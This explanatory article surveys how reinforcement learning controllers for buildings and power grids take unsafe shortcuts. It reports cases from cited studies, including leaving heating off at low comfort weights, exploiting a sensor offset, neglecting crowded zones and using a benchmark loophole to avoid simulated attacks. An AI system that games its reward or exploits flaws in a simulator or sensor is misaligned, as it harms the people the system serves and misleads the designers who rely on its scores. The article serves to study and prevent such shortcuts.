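# Unsafe shortcuts found by reinforcement learning controllers for buildings and power grids

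## How does a learned controller run a building or a grid, and what counts as an unsafe shortcut?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Engineers have applied RL to heating and cooling equipment, water heaters, car charging and the switching of high-voltage lines. The main appeal is saving energy. Buildings use about 40% of the world's energy. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) accounts for half of the energy used by buildings in the United States, according to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (Mason and Grijalva, 2019).

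A learned controller is usually rewarded for saving energy or money. But a building also has to keep people comfortable and supply them with fresh air, and a grid has to keep supplying power when a line fails. A controller can sometimes increase its reward by doing these jobs worse, which is an unsafe shortcut.

### One control step in a chiller plant

A chiller plant makes cold water to cool a large building. The water runs through coils, where it absorbs heat from the room air. A refrigeration machine called a chiller then moves that heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers outside release it by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran on two working chiller plants.

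Every five minutes the building management system, the computer that supervises the plant, records temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. The engineers picked 50 of the 176 available measurements, and these 50 numbers are the state. The controller responds with an action of 12 numbers. Some switch equipment on or off, for example by setting how many cooling towers and pumps run. Others are setpoints, target values for a local controller to reach. Each chiller, for instance, gets a target temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C) for its outgoing water.

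The policy is the rule that chooses an action for each state, and it is often a single neural network. Luo and colleagues built theirs as a search instead. A program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect the fixed limits on each setpoint. For each candidate, neural networks predict how much energy the plant will use over the next 15 minutes and how much 24 monitored quantities will change. The program discards candidates with a predicted violation and usually sends the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In about one step in twenty, it instead tries a promising action whose effects are less certain. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers running, because that choice commits the plant for hours.

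The building management system checks the controller's action and may alter it before local control loops carry it out. For example, a chiller with a setpoint of 44 °F adjusts its cooling until the water leaves at 44 °F. These loops mostly use PID control, which corrects according to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to add RL: it can tune a PID loop, replace it, work with a model-based planner, or send setpoints to the loops below. The DeepMind controller sent setpoints, which leaves a layer beneath it that can catch a forbidden value, but a local loop will still carry out an unwise setpoint.

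When the five minutes are over, the controller receives its reward, which is minus the energy the plant has used. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. People appear nowhere in that sum. At these two sites their comfort entered through limits, 24 on the measurements and another 59 on the actions, which the engineers and the facility managers had to write down one by one.

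### The same loop in a grid control room

Operators of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network between power stations and towns, go through a similar cycle. Power spreads over the network according to physics, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others and may overload them. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the main remedies. Operators can order some generators up and others down, which is called redispatch and costs money. They can also reroute the flow through topology control, by disconnecting or reconnecting a line, or by splitting a substation, which means moving connections from one busbar (the conductor that joins them) to another. Topology control costs next to nothing, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. In 2019 the French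 grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to find out whether RL could help. Its open-source simulator, Grid2Op, simulates a grid in five-minute steps.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one such step on a network of 186 lines and 62 generators. The state includes which lines are in service, how heavily each is loaded, each generator's output, a forecast for the coming hour and the schedule of planned outages. When the forecast shows heavy congestion, the controller generates candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and applies the one with the lowest total penalty for predicted overloads, wasted renewable power and redispatch. The benchmark scores each simulated week, with 80% of the weight on operating cost, including blackouts, and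 20% on the share of renewable energy used. This controller is hand-designed; the team also tried learned components but detected no benefit. An RL policy follows the same cycle but chooses actions with a trained network instead of the search.

In practice, a human operator still decides whether to act on the computer's recommendations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in a working control room, which recommends ways to avoid congestion over the coming day and leaves full control with the operators. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that the use of RL on real grids remains limited. Most knowledge about RL on grids therefore comes from simulation.

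### Rules, models and learned policies

Most chiller plants run on a rule-based controller, which follows fixed rules that engineers write from experience and basic physics. A household thermostat is a simple example, starting the heating when the room temperature falls below a threshold. Engineers can read such rules and predict what they will do, but someone has to choose every threshold by hand, and no single set suits all weather and all loads.

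Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the rules with an explicit model of the plant. At each step, the controller uses a forecast to work out the best plan for perhaps the next 24 hours, carries out only the first move and then plans again. RL does its heavy computation beforehand, during training. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. The MPC controller took about four seconds per decision and the trained policy took 22 millionths of a second, although either is fast enough for a control step of 15 minutes. With RL, engineers also don't have to build and maintain a detailed physical model for each site, which is one reason Luo and colleagues give for choosing it. But RL needs a lot of data, and Luo and colleagues' plant yielded only about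 300 samples a day.

MPC controllers can take shortcuts too. Given the same objective, the MPC and RL controllers in the Brussels house behaved similarly. Liebeskind and colleagues compared them at twelve penalties for discomfort. At the highest penalty, their energy use differed by at most 2%, and at the lowest penalties both kinds left the heating off. The trade-off between comfort and energy use is harder to see in an RL controller, because an engineer can inspect an MPC controller's model and plan, while a trained network has only a few tens of thousands of weights to examine.

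### What the controller has to protect

In a building, the air must stay within a range of temperature and humidity, and enough fresh air must come in. Temperature is the easiest of these to score, and most studies of heating concentrate on it. They set a comfort band, the range of indoor temperatures that counts as acceptable, usually narrow while people are in and wider when they are out. Liebeskind and colleagues centred theirs on 22.5 °C and let it extend between 0.5 and 3 degrees either way in occupied hours, and between 3 and 10 degrees otherwise. They measured discomfort in Kelvin-hours (K h), where one Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour:

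C = Δt × Σ [max(0, L − T) + max(0, T − U)].

Here T is the room temperature at each step, L and U are the lower and upper edges of the band, and Δt is the length of a step in hours. A room that is two degrees too cold for three hours adds 6 K h. A room that is half a degree too cold for twelve hours adds the same amount, though most people would mind it much less. Stale air adds nothing to the total.

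The equipment also needs protection. At the sites Luo and colleagues describe, no chiller was allowed to turn on and off more than once in two hours, and running time had to balance across the chillers over several weeks. These limits are awkward for a controller that looks 15 minutes ahead.

According to van der Sar and colleagues, grid operators must always respect the heat limits of the lines, keep voltage within a safe range, and balance generation with demand. A line's loading is its current divided by the highest current it can safely carry. Above 1, or 100%, the line overheats and may sag dangerously close to the ground. In the benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, a line trips (disconnects automatically) after more than three overloaded steps in a row, or at once if its loading passes 2. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the usual voltage range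 as 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) adds a further requirement, N-1 security, which means the grid must be able to lose any one component and still stay within its limits. Unlike the other requirements, this one concerns failures that have not happened. A grid can run for weeks with every line below 100% of its capacity and still be one fault away from a cascade. A reward that counts only actual overloads does not measure this risk.

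### Three tests and four causes

A controller takes an unsafe shortcut when its behavior improves the reward but worsens a protected quantity, and the designers would have refused that trade-off if asked. The last condition excludes ordinary compromises. For example, if a manager agrees to cooler corridors at night in return for a lower bill, a controller that carries out that decision is not taking an unsafe shortcut.

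It is also the hardest test to apply, because designers seldom know all their requirements in advance. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation broke a limit, but could not list all the limits beforehand. Some of the limits they did list were too tight, and the team relaxed them because the rule-based controller was already taking actions that the RL controller was not allowed to take. Breaking a listed limit is therefore evidence of a shortcut but not proof, and obeying every limit on an incomplete list is only weak evidence that the controller took no shortcut.

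Violations can come about in four ways, and only three of them produce shortcuts.

One is a violation priced too low. Many designers put comfort into the reward as a weighted penalty,

reward = −energy − w × violation,

where w is the price of one unit of violation. If w is small enough, paying the penalty costs less than running the plant, and the controller pays.

A requirement may also be missing altogether. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulator for cooling plants that includes a deliberately easy practice task with no temperature requirement. The best policy for that task is to run zero chillers. In a real specification, a requirement would more likely be missing because nobody thought to mention it, and engineers could not fix the problem by increasing a weight because the reward would have no term for that requirement.

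Controllers can also raise their scores by exploiting flaws in a sensor or a simulator. The grid benchmark used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues includes simulated attacks that disconnect lines, but an attack in a region fails to start if one of that region's attackable lines is already disconnected. The team noticed this rule and had their controller keep one line open in each of three regions. Over 764 test scenarios, the grid suffered 62 attacks. With that feature off, it suffered 2,378, and the number of scenarios completed fell from 706 to 679. On a real grid, an open line would not deter attackers, and the team notes that an attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. In this case people found the loophole and disclosed it, but an RL policy trained on the same benchmark could find it through the score alone, and the score would not reveal that it had.

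A controller can also benefit from sensor errors. At one of the chiller plants, the thermometers inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the master thermometer on the common pipe, which had a limit of 45 °F. The RL controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, so that the master thermometer showed exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is reasonable because the limit applied to the master reading. But if the master thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm while the master reading stayed within the limit.

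Plain errors differ from shortcuts because they earn the controller no extra reward. In an early version of the prediction model at the same sites, predictions barely depended on the controller's actions, because the rule-based controller had hardly varied its actions in the historical data. A policy that relies on such a model chooses badly and gains nothing by it. Similarly, a grid policy that blacks out a region in a storm unlike anything in its training also loses reward. Standard RL maximises average reward and gives no hard guarantee for rare events, so such errors can be as dangerous as any shortcut.

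Unlike an error, a shortcut raises the reward used in training, so a trick that earns reward in the simulator but fails in the plant is still a shortcut. The distinction matters because more training on better data tends to fix an error but can make a shortcut worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point to earlier experiments in which the real objective first improved along with the reward, then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising.

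### The conventional controller as the yardstick

A count of violations means little without a conventional controller for comparison, because conventional controllers break limits too. In the Brussels house, the conventional controller accumulated 59 K h of discomfort in an average two-week test, about 4 K h a day. Half of this discomfort came in the two hours after the comfort band changed, because the controller had no forecast and did not warm the house before the family's hours began. The RL controllers with the highest of the twelve penalties on discomfort left 13 to 14 K h, a clear improvement. *ThermoForce* (2026), a test of a model-based controller on a benchmark of the same type, reports 33 to 84% less discomfort and 4 to 9% less energy use than with the built-in controller. In the real chiller plants, the rule-based controller also sometimes crossed the written limits, at a rate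 comparable to that of the RL controller.

But a weak baseline can make a learned controller look better than it is. The conventional controller in the Brussels house aimed only 0.2 degrees above the lower edge of the temperature band, so it was bound to fall below the band often. On the grid benchmark, a score of zero for operating cost corresponds to doing nothing, which no human operator would do. The comparison also has to treat each quantity separately, because fewer Kelvin-hours do not make up for a chiller that starts six times an hour.

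### Reward hacking

The general name for all this is reward hacking. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect cases from across machine learning in which a system satisfied the letter of its task without doing what its makers wanted. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total that a policy π earns under the reward in use, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the reward the designers really have in mind. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

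J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. They show that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense once all possible policies are in play. The definition can therefore warn that trouble is possible, but it cannot pick out the controllers that are in trouble.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition of reward hacking closer to what an engineer needs. They start from a base policy under which the training reward and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the training reward does worse on the true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic control example, average speed seems a reasonable proxy for short journey times. But self-driving cars trained on average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the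 main road moving fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

With the conventional controller as the base policy, this is very nearly the right comparison for buildings and grids, except that Laidlaw and colleagues combine everything the designers care about into a single true reward. A policy that saves a lot of energy but lets the air go somewhat stale might therefore still score higher than the base policy, depending on how much weight the true reward gives to fresh air, and nobody at the plant has written that weight down. The three tests consider fresh air separately and check whether the designers would have accepted the loss.

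## Why can leaving the heating off be the best policy under the reward?

Most RL controllers for heating and cooling learn from a weighted penalty on discomfort:

reward = −energy − w × discomfort.

*SINERGYM* (2024) describes Sinergym, an open-source testbed whose default reward combines power use with the number of degrees outside the comfort band. The user sets the relative weight of the two.

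In the reward, w sets the most energy worth using to avoid each unit of discomfort. If avoiding it takes more energy than that in every hour of the winter, the best policy is to leave the heating off.

### One house at twelve prices

Liebeskind and colleagues varied how heavily the reward weighs energy use against discomfort. They simulated a 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump and no cooling. The family of five who live there are home at night and all weekend. The controller sets how hard the heat pump's compressor works. Its reward measures discomfort in degrees outside the comfort band, and energy as electricity use in kWh per square metre per day, divided by 0.5. This scaling keeps both terms near 1 in normal operation.

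The team spaced twelve weights evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 2. For the whole house, one Kelvin-hour of discomfort counts as much as 0.08 kWh of electricity at a weight of 0.02, and as much as 8 kWh at a weight of 2.

They trained two RL algorithms at each of twelve weights. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy that picks actions partly at random, which helps it explore. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a single best action for each state and adds noise during training. For each algorithm and weight, the team tried 128 combinations of training settings, then trained the best one five times from different random starts. The MPC controller minimized the same energy and discomfort terms at the same weights. Each test covered 14 days that the team had not used for training or tuning. The published averages cover the three test periods outside summer.

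At the lowest weights the heat pump stayed off, and discomfort reached 2,390 K h per test, about 40 times as much as with the conventional controller.

### The price at which heating starts to pay

Liebeskind and colleagues do not work out a break-even price. The following estimate is not theirs, but it uses only their averages.

Take the SAC controller at the highest weight as an example of comfortable heating. It used 2.11 kWh per square metre in 14 days, or about 0.15 per day. Divided by 0.5, that is an average energy cost of 0.30. An unheated house uses no energy, but its 2,390 K h spread over 336 hours come to an average of 7.1 degrees outside the band. Heating and not heating therefore earn the same reward when

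0.30 = 7.1 × w, so w ≈ 0.04.

Heating still leaves about 0.04 degrees of discomfort on average, which hardly changes the result. At a discomfort weight of 0.02, the total penalty is 0.14 for the cold house and 0.30 for the warm one, so leaving the heating off is clearly the better policy. Heating is better at a weight of 2, where the cold house's penalty rises to about 14 and the warm one's stays below 0.4.

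The estimate fits the team's results, in which energy use and discomfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. The change was gradual because a controller can do more than heat fully or not at all. It can heat only in the hours when warming the building by a degree takes little energy, which may improve the reward even at a weight below 0.04, while the degrees that take the most energy improve it only at weights far above that.

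The MPC controller also left the heating off at low weights, although it had a model of the house and perfect weather forecasts and did not learn by trial and error. The objective therefore caused the cold house, and a better learning algorithm or more training data would have produced the same result.

This argument is weaker for weights in the middle of the range. The MPC controller started heating only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.107, while the RL controllers started at lower weights. Floor heating stores heat for a long time, but the MPC controller planned only 24 hours ahead and gave no value to heat left in the floor after that. This short horizon probably contributed to the cold at weights just above the break-even weight, while the objective is enough to explain the cold at weights well below it.

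The team chose a wide range of weights to map the whole trade-off, and no one proposed running a real house at 0.02. But a designer can value comfort that little without noticing, because the effect of a weight depends on the units. For example, someone who enters power in watts and discomfort in degrees, and weights the two equally, has treated one degree of discomfort as no worse than one extra watt of power.

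### What each further Kelvin-hour costs

The trade-off curves of energy against discomfort for all twelve weights lie close together for the three controllers, and the weight mainly determines where on the curve a controller ends up. The curve is steep at one end and nearly flat at the other. At a weight of 0.375, the RL controllers had already removed about 96% of the discomfort of the unheated house. Raising the weight to 2 increased their energy use by only 5 to 9% and cut the remaining discomfort to about a seventh of its previous level.

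The table gives the extra energy needed to avoid one more Kelvin-hour. The last column multiplies the study's figures by the floor area. In the last three rows, the comparison is with versions of the controllers that treat the comfort band as a strict limit.

| Part of the curve | kWh per m² for each K h avoided | kWh for the whole house |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.0004 to 0.003 | 0.08 to 0.6 |
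| Weights from 0.375 to 2 | up to 0.034 | up to 6.5 |
| From 2 to a strict limit, MPC | 0.069 | 13 |
| From 2 to a strict limit, SAC | 0.13 | 25 |
| From 2 to a strict limit, DDPG | 0.39 | 75 |

Some discomfort is unavoidable, because the house can start a test outside its comfort band and has no cooling for warm spells. Even the strict MPC controller left 4 K h of discomfort. Perfect comfort is therefore not a sensible target for this house, and someone has to decide how much discomfort to accept.

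Setting the weight too low is worse than setting it too high. In this house, using a weight of 2 when 0.4 would be enough wastes less than a tenth of the energy, but using 0.02 when 0.1 would be enough leaves the family without heating. A designer who is unsure of the right weight should therefore err on the high side.

### How designers choose the weight

In practice, designers mostly choose the reward weights by trial, according to a December 2025 review by Eisuke Togashi, *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC control*, cited by Liebeskind and colleagues. The review covered 79 studies and found 68 different reward structures. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), citing the same review in *PIRS*, add that most of these rewards suit one problem and rarely carry over to other building types or climates.

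Designers who choose the weight by trial train a policy, look at the temperatures and the energy bill, change the weight and train again. They will notice an unheated house on the first plot, but they are less likely to notice one cold room out of fifteen, and they learn little about the next building.

Some researchers keep the default weight instead. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses Sinergym's default of 0.5 in most of its experiments and describes it as a complete balance between comfort and power. But the reward also multiplies each term by a scaling constant. Doubling the constant on power has the same effect as doubling the weight on power, so 0.5 is a balance only if the constants already put comfort and power on the right relative scale.

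Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how well a tuned weight transfers, in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* They used the simulator of the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which a single policy has to control buildings it was not trained on. They ran one MPC controller with the same model and solver throughout, changing only the weight on comfort. For comparison, they ran a version that had to stay inside the comfort band whenever its model predicted it could.

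Economists call the marginal cost of meeting a requirement its shadow price. In theory, a penalty proportional to the violation gives the same result as a strict limit once its weight exceeds the shadow price. Below that, the controller gives up comfort wherever the marginal cost of providing it exceeds the weight. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 30 training scenarios. With a weight of 10,000, the controller's total score was within 0.2% of the strict version's. At 3,000, it saved 3% of energy and carbon, but its comfort loss rose to six times that of the strict version. At 1,000, it practically abandoned comfort, and the comfort loss was more than 800 times as high.

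They then tried the same weights on 48 new buildings. The weight of 10,000, which had been the best on the training scenarios, nearly doubled the comfort loss compared with the strict version, and the weight of 3,000 multiplied it by about 75. The damage depended on the climate. With the weight of 10,000, the total score was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. The shadow price varies between buildings, so a weight just above it in one building can be below it in another.

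Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, tried to remove this dependence by dividing each building's energy use by the amount a conventional controller uses in the same type of building and climate. The same weight still had different effects in different buildings. When they raised the weight on energy, the policy for a small office switched the HVAC system off, while temperatures in a medium-sized office hardly changed. They again chose the weight by trial, settling on 0.5 because it produced no policies that switched the system off in any of their test buildings.

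The effect of a given weight also depends on climate. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained policies for buildings in five simulated cities with a weight of 0.1 on energy and 0.9 on discomfort, then scored the same policies with other weights. In London and New York, the simulator's default settings scored better than the trained policy once the weight on energy passed about 0.5. In Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, this happened only at higher energy weights. The New York default starts heating when the indoor temperature falls to 12 °C and starts cooling at 37 °C, so with apparently equal weights, a building with almost no climate control scored about as well as a comfortable one. Yu and colleagues did not retrain the policies at the new weights, so their result does not show what a policy trained at 0.5 would do.

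In a similar check on their own runs, Chen and colleagues cut the weight on comfort in the competition's score from 0.6 to 0.006. The controller that had abandoned comfort and left the building cold then scored 28% better than the strict one.

### Linear and squared penalties

The Brussels reward applies the same penalty for every degree of deviation. Many other rewards apply a higher penalty per degree as the deviation grows, and this changes which policy gets the highest reward.

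A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose that an unheated room is D degrees too cold, that each degree of warming costs k in energy, and that the controller leaves the room d degrees too cold. With a linear penalty, the total cost is

k(D − d) + w × d.

This is a straight line in d, so the lowest cost lies at one end. If w is greater than k, the controller heats the room fully. If w is less than k, it does not heat at all. With a squared penalty, the cost is

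k(D − d) + w × d²,

which is lowest at d = k/2w, as long as that is less than D.

With the rough values from the Brussels house, k is 0.04 and D is 7.1. At a weight of 0.03, the room ends up 7.1 degrees too cold under the linear penalty and about 0.7 degrees too cold under the squared penalty. The squared penalty therefore prevents deep cold even at a low weight. But the first fraction of a degree below the band adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, so the room always stays slightly too cold, however high the weight. A manager who treats the edge of the band as a firm limit would find it broken all winter.

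Other rewards combine these penalty shapes or make them steeper. The Smart Buildings Challenge uses a linear penalty up to 5 degrees outside the band and a squared penalty beyond that. Sinergym offers an exponential penalty, which penalizes large deviations very heavily. According to *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, researchers have not agreed on which form works best.

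Squaring the temperature error in the penalty does not guarantee that a controller will keep the system on, as Taboga and colleagues' small office showed. At the highest weight they tried, the reward for saving all the energy that the conventional controller uses equalled the penalty for an average squared error of 5, or a steady deviation of about 2.2 degrees. If an office's temperature deviates by less than that with the system off, switching off can be the best policy.

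Zaregarizi and Yavari measured comfort with a standard index, the Predicted Mean Vote, instead of in degrees. The index uses air temperature, radiant heat, air speed, humidity, activity and clothing to estimate how warm or cold people feel. Their simulated dataset had no indoor air temperatures, so they used the outdoor temperature in the formula and acknowledged this as a limitation. Because a controller cannot change the outdoor temperature, the comfort term in that reward varies with the season whatever the controller does. The term therefore gives the controller no incentive to keep the rooms comfortable, and increasing its weight would not help.

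### What averages hide

A linear penalty, such as total Kelvin-hours, does not depend on how discomfort is spread over time. A squared penalty partly does, and is twice as large for a two-degree deviation lasting seven hours as for a one-degree deviation lasting fourteen.

Some rewards count discomfort only when people are present, or count it more heavily then. This saves energy in empty rooms, which is usually what the owner wants. But the controller also earns more reward by letting the building cool down and restarting the heating as late as possible, so if the forecast is wrong, the first people to arrive may be cold. A reward that counts only scheduled hours also leaves out the discomfort of a cleaner who comes in at five in the morning.

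Rewards for larger buildings also combine temperature errors across rooms. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) adds up how many degrees each of eight rooms is outside 20 to 26 °C. Taboga and colleagues average the squared error over all zones, the separately controlled parts of a building. In their medium-sized office with 15 zones, one zone 3 degrees off target adds the same penalty as all 15 zones being about 0.8 degrees off.

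A reward that averages comfort across rooms can favor neglecting a room when some rooms need more energy to heat than others. Averaging alone does not create this incentive, because heating one room also takes only a small share of the building's energy. A corner room with large windows needs more energy per degree than an inner room, but the reward gives the same credit for warming either. If that credit outweighs the energy penalty for the inner room but not for the corner room, the best policy heats only the inner room. Shared equipment makes this worse. If the central unit has to supply warmer air to the whole floor to keep one distant room comfortable, the energy penalty for heating that room includes the energy used to warm the other rooms' air. The building's average temperature can look fine even while a room is left cold.

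The Smart Buildings Challenge weights each zone's discomfort by the number of people in it, so one person working alone in a cold room counts a tenth as much as ten people in an equally cold meeting room. The score is meant to measure lost productivity, and the weighting is defensible for that purpose. But it does little to protect someone who is old or ill, because it ignores how much the cold harms each person.

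Combining rooms in one reward can also make the discomfort penalty harder to learn from, even when its weight is high enough. Chen and colleagues trained an RL controller with the competition's reward, whose weight on comfort is about four times the shadow price on the training scenarios. Keeping the zones comfortable was therefore the best policy, but the controller did not learn it. They suspect this is because all zones share a single reward, in which one zone's violation is a small part of the total. Between 400,000 and 3 million training steps, the average total loss fell slightly, from 0.050 to 0.047 per step, while the part due to discomfort rose from 0.006 to 0.021. The longest training covered only two runs and the results fluctuated a good deal, so the rise may be partly noise. But the controller consistently failed to reach the comfort band, and this failure was not visible in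 the higher total score.

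## Which shortcuts appear in simulated buildings?

Leaving the heating off is an extreme case. In most published simulations, the trained controller keeps the equipment running but lets the temperature drift a degree outside the comfort band, or lets one room get too hot or too cold. These lapses are easy to find because a simulator records conditions in every room at every step. There is much less evidence on shortcuts that reduce fresh air, wear out equipment or exploit errors in the simulator.

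### At the edge of the comfort band

Most reward functions treat every temperature inside the comfort band as equally good. The policy that uses the least energy therefore keeps a room near the lower edge of the band in winter and near the upper edge in summer, where a small error takes the temperature out of the band.

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* gives an example from a data centre. The team used Sinergym to train SAC, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, and TD3, a refinement of DDPG. They simulated a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre, each in hot, mixed and cool climates. The data centre had to stay between 18 and 27 °C, and its rule-based controller corrected the setpoints one degree at a time when a zone left that range.

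In all three climates, TD3 earned more reward than the rule-based controller. It saved a good deal of power by letting the rooms sit near 27 °C. They exceeded that limit more often than under the rule-based controller, but always by less than 0.7 °C, and they never fell below 18 °C. The team argues that the time outside the range makes this policy look worse than it is, which seems right if 27 °C is only a recommendation. If it is a firm limit, the team suggests a more conservative controller.

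In the office, no algorithm earned as much reward as a rule with one pair of setpoints for summer and another for the rest of the year. SAC came closest, but under its control the office was at times 1.6 °C too warm or 2.4 °C too cold. The cold spells came mostly in summer, when the comfort band moved up from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C and the policy adapted poorly to the change. This kind of failure lowers the policy's reward, so it is an error rather than a shortcut.

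Some rewards also stop increasing the penalty for discomfort beyond a certain point. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the cooling valves of hotel air-conditioning units. Its comfort penalty stops growing once the temperature is 2 °C off target, so a room 5 °C off is penalized no more than a room 2 °C off. In one simulated training run, the policy spent between 11 and 51% of steps beyond 2 °C, where a small improvement did not reduce the penalty. The team also decided against a bonus for using less energy than a target amount, because the policy would then earn reward for keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed.

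### Eight houses in Morocco

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* gives the clearest figures on energy and comfort. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues simulated eight small houses at a research park in Ben Guerir, Morocco. Each house is one zone, and all eight share an outdoor unit that supplies them with refrigerant for heating or cooling. They trained one policy with PPO and one with SAC, and compared both with a rule-based controller over a simulated year. Every ten minutes, each policy chooses a heating setpoint between 15 and 23 °C and a cooling setpoint between 23 and 30 °C for each zone. The comfort band is 20 to 26 °C.

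| Controller | HVAC energy in a year | Saving | Steps with any zone out of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 8,330 kWh | – | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 27.6% | 37.8% |

Both policies did better than the rules on both measures. SAC saved the most energy between June and September, when it used 35 to 45% less than the rules. The team attributes this to pre-cooling, or cooling the houses before the hottest hours.

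The last column is a strict measure because a step counts if any of the eight zones is even slightly out of band. If each zone were out of band 6% of the time, independently of the others, about 39% of steps would count. SAC's 37.8% could therefore consist of brief, small lapses spread over all the houses.

The degree-hours, which are the same as Kelvin-hours, rule this out. The median zone accumulated 615 over the year with PPO and 4,513 with SAC. Zone 6, a 16-square-metre house for up to eight people and the most crowded of the eight zones, accumulated 10,713 with SAC. At least one zone was out of band in 37.8% of steps, or about 3,300 hours, so Zone 6 was out of band for at most that long. It must therefore have been at least 3.2 degrees outside the band on average while it was out. The policy could set the cooling setpoint as high as 30 °C, so it could let temperatures rise that far above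 the band.

Ziadi and colleagues explain that a crowded room warms up quickly and that SAC's energy-saving policy failed to anticipate this, which would make the overheating in Zone 6 an error. The policy could instead have taken a shortcut, accepting the heat because cooling the room was not worth the energy. But the reward gave no obvious reason to neglect this room, because the energy needed to cool a room by one more degree depends mostly on its walls and windows, not on the number of people in it. Both policies were also trained on the same kind of reward and ended up far apart, which suggests that at least one had not found the best policy.

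### Baselines that are easy to beat

The rule-based controller in the Moroccan houses raises the heating setpoint only after a room has fallen below 19.5 °C, and lowers the cooling setpoint only after it has passed 26.5 °C. Both thresholds are half a degree outside the comfort band, so the controller responds only after a violation has begun. Comparison with this baseline clearly makes both policies look better on comfort. The team later retrained PPO with 99% of the weight on comfort to certify its safety, and all eight zones then stayed within the band all year. The equipment could therefore have prevented the violations in the table, though perhaps only by using much more energy.

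It is less clear whether the baseline exaggerates the energy savings. Better rules would start heating and cooling sooner, which might use more energy and make SAC's saving look larger. But they could also pre-cool the houses on a schedule and achieve part of the same saving. Ziadi and colleagues expect a well-tuned MPC or PID controller to narrow the margins.

Comparing the two policies with each other avoids the problem. SAC used 26% less energy than PPO, but its median zone had about seven times as much discomfort. A facility manager might accept that trade-off in an empty house, but probably not in an occupied one.

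Google's building benchmark has a similar problem. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes an open simulator and data from 11 real buildings. The Smart Buildings Challenge uses the same software. The reward combines comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and its maximum is zero.

*Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, by Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, trained SAC and DDPG to control the hot water and supply air temperatures in the benchmark's model of a two-storey office in California. Over the two training weeks in July, SAC scored −119.2, DDPG −115.2 and the building's existing schedule −167.5. Both policies also beat the schedule in two-week tests that started in August, September, October and November.

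The team then averaged the DDPG policy's actions over longer and longer blocks of time and replayed the averages as a fixed schedule. Even with week-long blocks, which leave only one pair of setpoints for the week, this schedule beat the building's own. They conclude that the existing schedule is inefficient. They report only the total reward, so their results do not show whether the learned policies reduced comfort.

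Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, examined the same office on a mild July day, with 15 to 20 °C outside. The existing schedule heats the water to 77 °C during working hours that day. Li and Zhang instead held both settings at their lowest allowed values all day, which reduced the day's energy cost from $41.27 to $35.51 with no comfort violations. SAC, trained in the usual way, did worse than these constant settings, with an energy cost of $37.18, mainly because its training began with examples recorded from the wasteful schedule.

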